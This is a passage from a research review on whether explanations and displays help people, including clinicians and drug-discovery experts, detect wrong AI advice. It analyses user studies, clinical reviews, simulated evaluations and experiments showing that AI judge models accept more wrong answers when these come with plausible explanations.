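An expert can check the links in a biological path from a drug to a disease one at a time, but every link can be true even if the drug doesn't work. This differs from checking a route through a maze, which is a solution if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall.

Amyloid protein builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The enzyme BACE1 helps to produce it, and the drug verubecestat blocks BACE1. Egan and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Mild-to-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease*, found that the drug lowered amyloid but didn't slow patients' decline. An expert who had checked every link in this path from drug to disease would have found nothing wrong, but she also needed to know whether lowering amyloid at that stage of the disease would help, and none of the links showed that.

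Other drugs fail because they never reach the right tissue, the body compensates for the blocked protein, or an effective dose is toxic. A path could include some of this information, but not what nobody has discovered yet.

Checking the links can still save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates will succeed, and all the links are true for those 10 and for 54 of the 90 that will fail. An expert who drops every candidate with a false link removes 36 failures and no successes, so the laboratory needs 6.4 tests per success instead of 10. But each of the 64 remaining candidates still has only about a 16% chance of working, up from 10%. If the model got the mechanism wrong for some successful drugs, the expert will drop those too.

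DrugExplorer's participants took about a minute per pair when they used paths. That is enough time to compare a path with what they remember, but not to look up the experiments behind it. A specialist who spent ten minutes on each of four links per candidate would need more than 66 hours to check 100 candidates. Checking this thoroughly might be reasonable for a shortlist of ten, where a wasted experiment takes weeks.

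### Deciding before the model does

One way to discourage people from accepting an AI's advice unthinkingly is to make them think before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of doing this in an experiment where 199 people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by replacing an ingredient. In one version, participants chose a replacement before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their choice. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in a third they had to wait for it.

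As a group, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is another reason not to choose a display by its popularity. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed demanding mental work, so they may be less useful for the people most prone to over-reliance.

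The combined result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from recording a judgment first. In the re-arrest experiment mentioned earlier, doing so made no clear difference to accuracy.

Judging a candidate before seeing the explanation makes people put in more effort, but it doesn't make the answer easier to check. A pharmacologist who knows the disease may notice a conflict between her judgment and the path. If she has never heard of the drug, her judgment will be a guess, and she will learn very little from a conflict. At one minute per candidate, judging a list of 200 also takes more than three hours. However, a laboratory that keeps the first judgments can later find out whether the explanations changed its experts' minds in the right direction.

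### Scoring the explanation

Software can do some of the checking instead. A study by He and colleagues scored written explanations of a model's answers about photographs that participants couldn't see. For the "visual fidelity" score, software breaks an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, such as whether the street is busy. A second model answers them from the photograph, and the score is the share of yes answers. For the "contrastiveness" score, the software hides any mention of the answers in the explanation, then measures how strongly what remains supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives.

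The model had to choose a word to describe a surface in one photograph. It chose "empty", but the right answer was "crowded". According to its explanation, a black cat sitting in front of a computer screen emphasised the emptiness. The explanation scored 50% for fidelity and under 40% for contrastiveness.

Showing people the product of the two scores raised their accuracy on a set of everyday questions from 59.1% to 70.2% and cut over-reliance from 60.7% to 45.3%. The published improvements of 11.1% and 15.4% are therefore percentage points, equivalent to a relative rise of about a fifth in accuracy and a relative fall of a quarter in over-reliance.

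The random-score group described earlier makes the comparison more informative. The counts in the table follow from the published rates. Each group made 300 judgments, half of them about correct answers. "Unsure" counts as not accepting when calculating d′.

| | Explanation only | With a random score | With the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 150 | 118 | 104 | 122 |
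| Wrong answers accepted, out of 150 | 91 | 76 | 68 |
| Unsure, out of 300 | 26 | 43 | 28 |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

Showing people a random number reduced over-reliance about two-thirds as much as showing them the real score. But only the real score made them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, roughly doubling d′, a measure of that ability. If people accepted candidates at the same rates from a list of 100 possible discoveries, ten of them true, the laboratory would need about six tests per success with the score and eight without it.

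It is less clear that the score helped people check anything. When He and colleagues relabelled the same numbers, for example as the AI's general confidence, the results hardly changed. Participants may have treated the score as a second opinion on the answer and ignored what it was supposed to measure about the explanation. If so, their success would be evidence against the claim that people must verify an answer to benefit, but the benefit would have come from the score rather than the explanation.

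One version gave people a list to inspect, showing which details in the explanation the second model had confirmed and which it had not. With this list, accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 62.9% for the fidelity score as a number, and people accepted 45.3% of the wrong answers instead of 58.7%. With a list of the alternative answers that the explanation also supported, accuracy was 61.3%, slightly lower than the 64.1% for the contrastiveness score as a number.

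Computing the scores cost He and colleagues only about $120. The harder requirement is a second model with access to the evidence. Their main checker, GPT-4o, answered 91% of the everyday questions correctly, compared with about 70% for the model that participants were judging. Two smaller checkers gave similar fidelity scores, so the checker doesn't have to be the best available, but it does need the photograph. No comparable evidence shows whether an untested drug works. A checker could confirm that the literature supports each link in a path, but verubecestat, which failed in clinical trials, would have passed that check.

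The scores were also less informative on harder material. The average gap between the combined scores for correct and wrong answers was 0.30 on the everyday questions but only 0.13 on exam-style questions from many subjects. A model can describe a diagram accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Showing where a claim came from

An analyst can check a statement about data much more easily if she can see how the software produced it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchases. Hovering over the number opens a panel showing that the software selected visitors from South Africa on mobile devices, found that 67.3% put something in their basket and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. This shows the reader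 that 31.3% is a share of all such visitors, not only of those who put something in their basket.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The statements came with no explanation, with the computer code and its output, or with these citations.

In one of the experiments, all ten statements were correct. Average ratings were 0.93 without an explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations. The higher ratings can't show that anyone checked the statements, because explanations that merely persuaded people would have raised the ratings too.

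For the other experiment, the researchers put errors into four of the statements. In two they overstated a correct result, for instance by reporting a ratio of 1,844 as "over 2,000". In the other two they left out a step, so that a figure supposedly about customers aged 45 to 70 described all ages.

| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
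| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without explanations, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. The citations seem to have reversed this completely, but the display also marked each wrong claim in red and highlighted the discrepancy, so participants could have given the right rating by noticing the colour. The experiment needed a group that saw citations without the red marks and another that saw red marks without citations.

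The code had no such marks, so it gives clearer evidence that people can use an analysis to find mistakes. The code lowered the average rating of wrong statements by 1.6 points and raised that of correct ones by 1.3. This is impressive because 16 of the 30 people in the group had little or no coding experience. However, they were still undecided about the wrong statements, which they rated 0.03 on average. One participant thought the facts "mostly matched" the code.

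The experiment also made checking easier than it would be in practice, because the panel was already open beside each statement. A real user has to decide to move the cursor over a claim, and the maze experiments suggest that people may not bother when the claim looks plausible and the stakes are low. Building such a system takes work too. The researchers met an expert analyst weekly for two months to choose nine kinds of analysis, and these cover only records of what visitors do on websites.

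In the experiment with errors, people who saw citations rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77, and those who saw code rated it at 1.80. Four of the ten statements were wrong, so the lower rating was arguably better.

Fact-checking raises the same problem, with text as the evidence. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that highlighting individual important words can't show how a claim and its evidence fit together. A display that links a name in the claim to the same name in the evidence shows the reader which two passages to compare. The thesis includes a 2026 study by Warren, Sun and colleagues, *Show Me the Evidence*, on how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts.

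Some evidence supports showing sources. Law and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on factual questions in which clickable sources helped people rely on a language model's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, especially when the display also highlighted inconsistencies. Checking takes time, because a source helps only if the reader opens it and understands it. In a drug path, each line could link to the paper behind it. An expert could then find out whether a claimed connection between a protein and a disease comes from a careful experiment or a weak correlation in one small sample.

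### Looking at too many pictures

An accurate citation shows that a pattern is in the data, but the pattern may still be a coincidence. The risk grows as people look at more displays, just as it does when a study measures many outcomes. If each meaningless chart has a 5% chance of showing something striking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n independent charts, or 64% for 20 charts and 95% for 60. A scientist who browses heatmaps or graph paths until one catches her eye is running many informal tests, and she probably won't remember the dull ones. If few of the patterns are real, most of her findings can be false even if she is rarely fooled.

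Zgraggen and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, had people explore artificial datasets, so the researchers knew which relationships were real. About 60% of the insights people reported were false. Statistical corrections exist, but they have to count every comparison a person made, including charts the person glanced at and dismissed. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, note that the correction Zgraggen and colleagues proposed requires someone to review the analyst's actions and eye movements by hand.

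Koonchanok and colleagues tried a much simpler approach, asking people to draw what they expected to see before showing them a chart. One question was how programmers' income relates to their free time. Participants tilted a line to show the direction and strength of the relationship and moved a slider to show how uncertain they were. The display filled with imaginary data points that matched their answer, refreshed five times a second, so they could see what their belief implied. They then saw a sample of data and described the relationship they thought lay behind it. Some samples reflected the true relationship, and others were misleading by chance.

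People who stated their expectations before seeing the data made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than people who stated them afterward. In a second experiment, the researchers also highlighted evidence against people's beliefs and showed how uncertain the sample was, but neither addition significantly improved the results further. Stating expectations first takes a few seconds per chart and needs no second model or expert, so even a moderate reduction in false discoveries makes it worthwhile.

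Stating an expectation first may work less well for discovery. The questions drew on common knowledge, and the researchers surveyed 40 people about their beliefs when preparing the true relationships. Expectations that are usually right help protect against a misleading sample. But if a drug works in a way that contradicts what experts believe, stating that belief first could make them dismiss the evidence. Koonchanok and colleagues recognised that people might become anchored to their initial beliefs. A laboratory could reduce this risk by using the stated expectation to flag surprises for testing on new data, rather than to discard them.

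Koonchanok and colleagues also describe a method by Buja and colleagues that doesn't depend on the viewer's beliefs. The researcher hides the real chart among decoys made from random data and asks someone who hasn't seen it to pick the odd one out. With 19 decoys, a random guess is right 5% of the time. Researchers could test a heatmap the same way, using models trained on shuffled labels to make the decoys. It is hard to make decoys realistic enough, because a chart of real data may stand out for reasons unrelated to the pattern of interest. A heatmap from a model that had learned to recognise the hospital's scanner might also stand out.

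## Do the results hold for experts, and can software stand in for participants?

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowdworkers, students or volunteers, and specialists might make better use of the same pictures. Medicine is the best place to test this, because many clinicians interpret images for a living. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, with 861 participants in total.

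Explanations raised trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, showed mixed results in six, did not change in four and declined in one.

### What the favourable counts include

These counts don't show how often the explanation itself helped, because Ud Din and colleagues also accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no model. In those comparisons, any benefit from the prediction counts as a benefit from the explanation.

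Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The review counts this as a positive result, but the prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. When the heatmaps led neurosurgeons to change their answers, nearly a third of the changes were wrong.

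Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, mapped 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, and their counts need the same caution. Explanations or displays of uncertainty featured prominently in 53. Of these, 38 reported benefits, while 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. These figures total more than 53, so some studies must have reported both.

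Counting studies also gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one. About two-thirds of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Jin's study was one of those eight. In another of the eight, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In a third, 45 emergency physicians saw heatmaps on chest X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

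Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that they did, and both used designs meant to make clinicians think harder, such as showing the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In another experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. The review left this experiment out of its main analysis because people had made the explanations by hand.

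Ud Din and colleagues think example images and altered images are more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people, in which those who saw altered images gave higher ratings for trust and satisfaction than those who saw either of two kinds of heatmap. But these participants, about a seventh of the review's 861, were not medical experts. They all saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether altered images work better than a prediction alone. In a smaller study, 16 clinicians improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. Testing examples further is reasonable, but it is too early to conclude that they help clinicians more than heatmaps do.

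### Ten clinicians, ten different reactions

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate from ultrasound images how far along a pregnancy was. Each participant judged 65 images first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, so the study can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The explanation used images and heatmaps to show which parts of earlier scans the model had compared with the new one.

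The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not significant. With only ten participants, the data are consistent with explanations changing the error by anything from a rise of about four days to a drop of almost seven. Participants also saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to any improvement.

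The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimate every time than they did with the explanations. As in Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, anything that made people follow the model more closely would have tended to improve their scores.

Participants differed widely, which the averages do not show. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some people's estimates became more accurate with explanations and others' became less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues could not use participants' age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit.

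Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between their rating and the change in error). This seems to contradict the evidence in earlier sections that ratings are a poor guide to usefulness, but with only ten participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. The correlation also doesn't show how the explanations helped. They could have persuaded people to follow a model that was more accurate than they were. Those people would improve, and might sincerely call the explanations helpful, without having learned to recognise the model's mistakes.

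Participants' confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, but their trust in the model did not. Some found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model's way of assessing images differed from a clinician's. By the end of the study, participants' average rating of their comfort with using such a model in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

### When the heatmap looks wrong to an expert

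Radiographers who specialise in writing diagnoses from X-rays know where to look for an injury, so they can easily see when a heatmap highlights somewhere else. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed 12 of them X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. The radiographers judged each image and then saw a heatmap. After all the images in an examination, they saw the model's verdict on whether anything was abnormal.

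In 144 judgments, a participant saw something abnormal in an image and compared its location with the heatmap. The heatmap highlighted none of the areas the participant had identified in 66 of these (45.8%), some in 46, and all in 32. Yet the radiographers' majority opinion agreed with the model's verdict on 26 of 30 examinations. They often thought the model was right but its heatmap pointed to the wrong place.

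A radiographer could reasonably take such a mismatch as a warning that the model had reached the right answer for a bad reason, though it may be a false alarm, like the tags that heatmaps highlighted even when the models were sound. Participants trusted the model less when they disagreed with its heatmap, and their trust was more strongly linked to agreement with the heatmap than to agreement with the verdict. A poor heatmap could therefore lead an expert to reject a good prediction.

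In this study, however, the advice had little effect on decisions. Participants said they would change their diagnosis in only two of 216 responses and might change it in another 35. The study can't show whether their caution was justified, because Rainey and colleagues had no independent diagnoses and treated the participants' majority opinion as the correct answer.

A later experiment by Rainey, Bond and colleagues, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), did have an independent answer key, based on reports from several specialists. It recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, and each was assigned three of 21 examinations. The AI model had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21, so participants had good reason to doubt it. The table shows average accuracy at each step.

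| | Before any advice | After the heatmap | After the model's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, model right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, model wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Students, model right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, model wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |

By the end, students and qualified radiographers had gained about the same amount when the model was right, but the students had lost more than twice as much when it was wrong (9.6 points compared with 4.3). The students also said they changed their minds significantly more often after the heatmap (23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers). This fits the idea that experts are better at resisting bad advice. However, the difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant, and the final figure for qualified radiographers when the model was wrong is based on only 39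 decisions.

The heatmaps reduced accuracy most when there was an injury to find. On those examinations, average accuracy across the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the model's diagnosis. The fall is the more reliable result, because participants judged the same image immediately before and after seeing the heatmap. They gave their final answer about the whole examination after looking at all its images again, so the diagnosis may not explain all of the rise. No group saw the diagnosis without a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether participants recovered fully from the heatmap's effect. Many participants also used their phones, which are much worse than hospital screens for viewing these images.

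In the randomised study mentioned earlier, published in *JAMA* in 2023, clinicians judged written patient cases and saw image explanations, which did not offset the harm from a deliberately biased model. Clinicians should be better able than crowdworkers to notice when a heatmap highlights something irrelevant to the disease, much as Adebayo and colleagues' participants in 2020 could notice a highlighted background. The *JAMA* result suggests that medical knowledge is not enough. One possible reason is that clinicians don't examine explanations more closely when they most need to. In an eye-tracking study described by Ud Din and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe.

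### From diagnosis to discovery

These studies weaken the claim that explanations failed in earlier experiments only because the participants were laypeople. Specialists can also follow wrong advice, and in the studies that separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation, the prediction helped them much more. The variation among Nicolson and colleagues' participants is also likely to matter in discovery. A laboratory that relies on two or three experts can't assume that a display with a good average effect will help each of them. The laboratory could test each expert on compounds with known results, but it would need many cases per person to distinguish a real difference from luck.

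The effects may not be the same size in discovery as in diagnosis, partly because feedback can come much more slowly. A radiologist has seen thousands of X-rays and has learned from later scans, operations or colleagues' opinions which of her judgments were wrong. A pharmacologist may wait years for such feedback, so she has far fewer chances to learn when a model's explanations mislead her.

A radiologist can also check a heatmap against the image. If the heatmap highlights a fracture she missed, she can look again and see it, much as people could check a highlighted route through a maze. A heatmap on a molecule may direct a chemist to a group of atoms, but looking at those atoms won't show her whether the molecule works. If heatmaps add little to X-ray reading, they probably don't add more to judging molecules.

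Diagnosis also mostly involves known diseases with known signs, so it is usually reasonable to trust an explanation that agrees with the textbook. In discovery, preferring such explanations could lead an expert to drop a drug that works in a new way.

The pregnancy study is closer to discovery than most of the others. Sonographers normally estimate the age of a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, so they had relevant knowledge but no training in judging it from an image by eye. The model was also much better at this task than they were. Experts assessing unfamiliar drugs may be in a similar position, but a discovery model can be wrong about most of its proposals, so deferring to it is much more harmful.

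### Training a program on what participants would see

Specialists are scarce, and the studies above tested only a few of the possible displays. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed an inexpensive way to choose which displays to test with people. Their method, SimEvals, tests whether a display contains enough information to answer the question participants will be asked.

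The researchers generate many examples of what a participant would see, each with the correct answer. They then train a separate machine-learning model, the "agent", to predict the answer from that information, and measure its accuracy on new examples. They repeat this for each display and for a version without an explanation. If the agent does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably contains little that participants could use.

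Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output. The second was to say whether the output would increase if one input increased. The third was a debugging task, which was to say whether a model had been trained on faulty data. In the faulty data, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of high-income people with the average age, 38, as sometimes happens when values are missing.

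The data were tables, not images, and the explanations scored how much each input mattered. Besides SHAP, the researchers tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one case, and a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The table gives results for two of the tasks, with about 20 crowdworkers in each group.

| Task and display | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
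|---|---|---|
| **Would the output increase?** | | |
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| **Was the training data faulty?** | | |
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the displays that gave agents a large advantage did the same for people. LIME was the best explanation for the first task and the worst for the second, so a researcher who chose a method for its popularity could easily have chosen the wrong one. On the remaining task, the agents' results matched those of an earlier human study by Hase and Bansal, in which LIME helped people more than another method.

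The agents were much less useful for predicting how well people would do. With LIME, an agent that had seen only four training examples scored 92.9%, while people who had practised on 15 averaged 69.4%. Smaller differences between the agents' scores did not predict differences between people's scores either. In the first task, agents scored slightly higher with SHAP than with no explanation, but people scored lower with it. Their 41.4% was below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally likely answers. They may have made the natural mistake of reading a positive SHAP score as a sign that increasing the input would increase the output. The agent learned from the correct answers how to read the scores, so its results could not reveal that mistake.

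An agent's result also depends on how much training it gets. When the task is to predict a model's output from its inputs, an agent with enough examples could learn to do so without an explanation and would then gain nothing from one, like Guo and colleagues' ideal user. In Chen and colleagues' results, LIME's advantage over no explanation shrank from 16 points with 32 training examples to 11 points with 1,000. Researchers should therefore test agents with different amounts of training, especially if experts will see few examples.

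For discovery, a SimEval could use drugs with known effects to test whether graph paths distinguish effective treatments from ineffective ones. A poor result would be a warning but would not prove the paths useless, because a pharmacologist may know things that an agent trained only on the displays would not, such as that one protein in a path is hard to reach with a drug.

### AI judges and plausible explanations

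A large AI model has background knowledge and can accept or reject an answer when given a picture. Researchers already use such models to grade other models' answers, so they might seem able to replace experts in user studies too.

Cai, Wang and colleagues tested how explanations affect AI models that judge answers to questions about images (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 2026). They gave 14 models 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a proposed answer, of which 84 were correct and 96 were wrong. The models saw the same image and answer without an explanation, with a plain justification, with step-by-step reasoning, and with arguments written to persuade.

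The researchers' main measure is the correct rejection rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects. Over-reliance, as defined earlier, is 100% minus this rate.

| Average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain | Step-by-step | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

A plain explanation misled the judges about as much as a deliberately persuasive one. But the judges also accepted more correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Average discrimination (d′) did not clearly change, while the criterion c fell by about 0.4. This is the pattern we would expect if explanations mainly persuade, and it is clearer here than in most experiments with people.

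A second test added a visual cue to the text explanations. It used 12 judges and 120 questions about objects in photographs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. When a red box also marked the object the answer named, they rejected 50.3%. Persuasive arguments without a box lowered the rate less, by 11.6 points to about 61%.

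The box showed where the object was even when the answer was wrong, just as a heatmap can highlight the bird in a photograph when the species is misidentified. An accurate box was therefore no reason to accept the answer. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw a plain explanation and a box (3.6%, compared with 13.7% without an explanation). d′, calculated from the average rates, was about 1.7 without an explanation, 1.9 with a plain one and 1.8 with the box. The box therefore seems to have made judges more willing to accept answers, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

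No human participants judged the same answers, so the similarity to people's behaviour doesn't show that these judges can stand in for people. The judges also differed greatly. With plain explanations, the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 41.7% to 10.4% for the model InternVL3.5-8B, but rose from 28.1% to 38.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A researcher who simulated participants with only one of these models could conclude that explanations make people much worse at rejecting wrong answers, or better at it, depending on the model.

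Empty explanations may also affect AI judges differently from people. Generic text with no relevant content made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers. Random highlights may have had the opposite effect on people in Lai and Tan's experiment. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a researcher couldn't safely use AI judges to predict how empty explanations affect people.

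Persuasive explanations also led judges to accept more wrong answers on questions they could usually answer themselves. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly, persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the effect varied between models. The instruction to be conservative raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

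### When simulated participants are worth using

Simulation is most useful for eliminating displays that contain too little information. If a well-trained agent can't use a heatmap to distinguish good predictions from bad ones, researchers have little reason to spend specialists' time on it, unless the specialists have relevant knowledge that the agent lacks. If the agent succeeds, the display is worth testing with people, who may still misread or ignore it.

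AI models can also help prepare a study. Cai and colleagues used one to find questions with unclear wording, poor images or incorrect labels before testing the judges. They also removed every question the model answered wrongly, which would be risky in a study of discovery. Experts may most need help with the cases a model gets wrong, so a person should review those cases before discarding them.

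Testing AI judges clearly makes sense when they make the decision themselves. If a laboratory uses an AI model to reduce 10,000 candidates to the 50 that its chemists will see, the model is the user of any explanation attached to a candidate. The laboratory should check how many known failures the model accepts with and without the explanations. If the explanations only make the model accept candidates more readily, the laboratory could withhold them at that stage.

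Using simulated participants to estimate how much a display will help experts is much harder to defend. Researchers would first have to show that the simulation predicts how real experts respond to displays it was not tuned on, including which wrong candidates they accept. They would need to repeat at least part of that check for a new kind of display or a new AI model. Because the check requires experts to test the original displays, the simulation would save money only on later displays similar enough for the results to hold.
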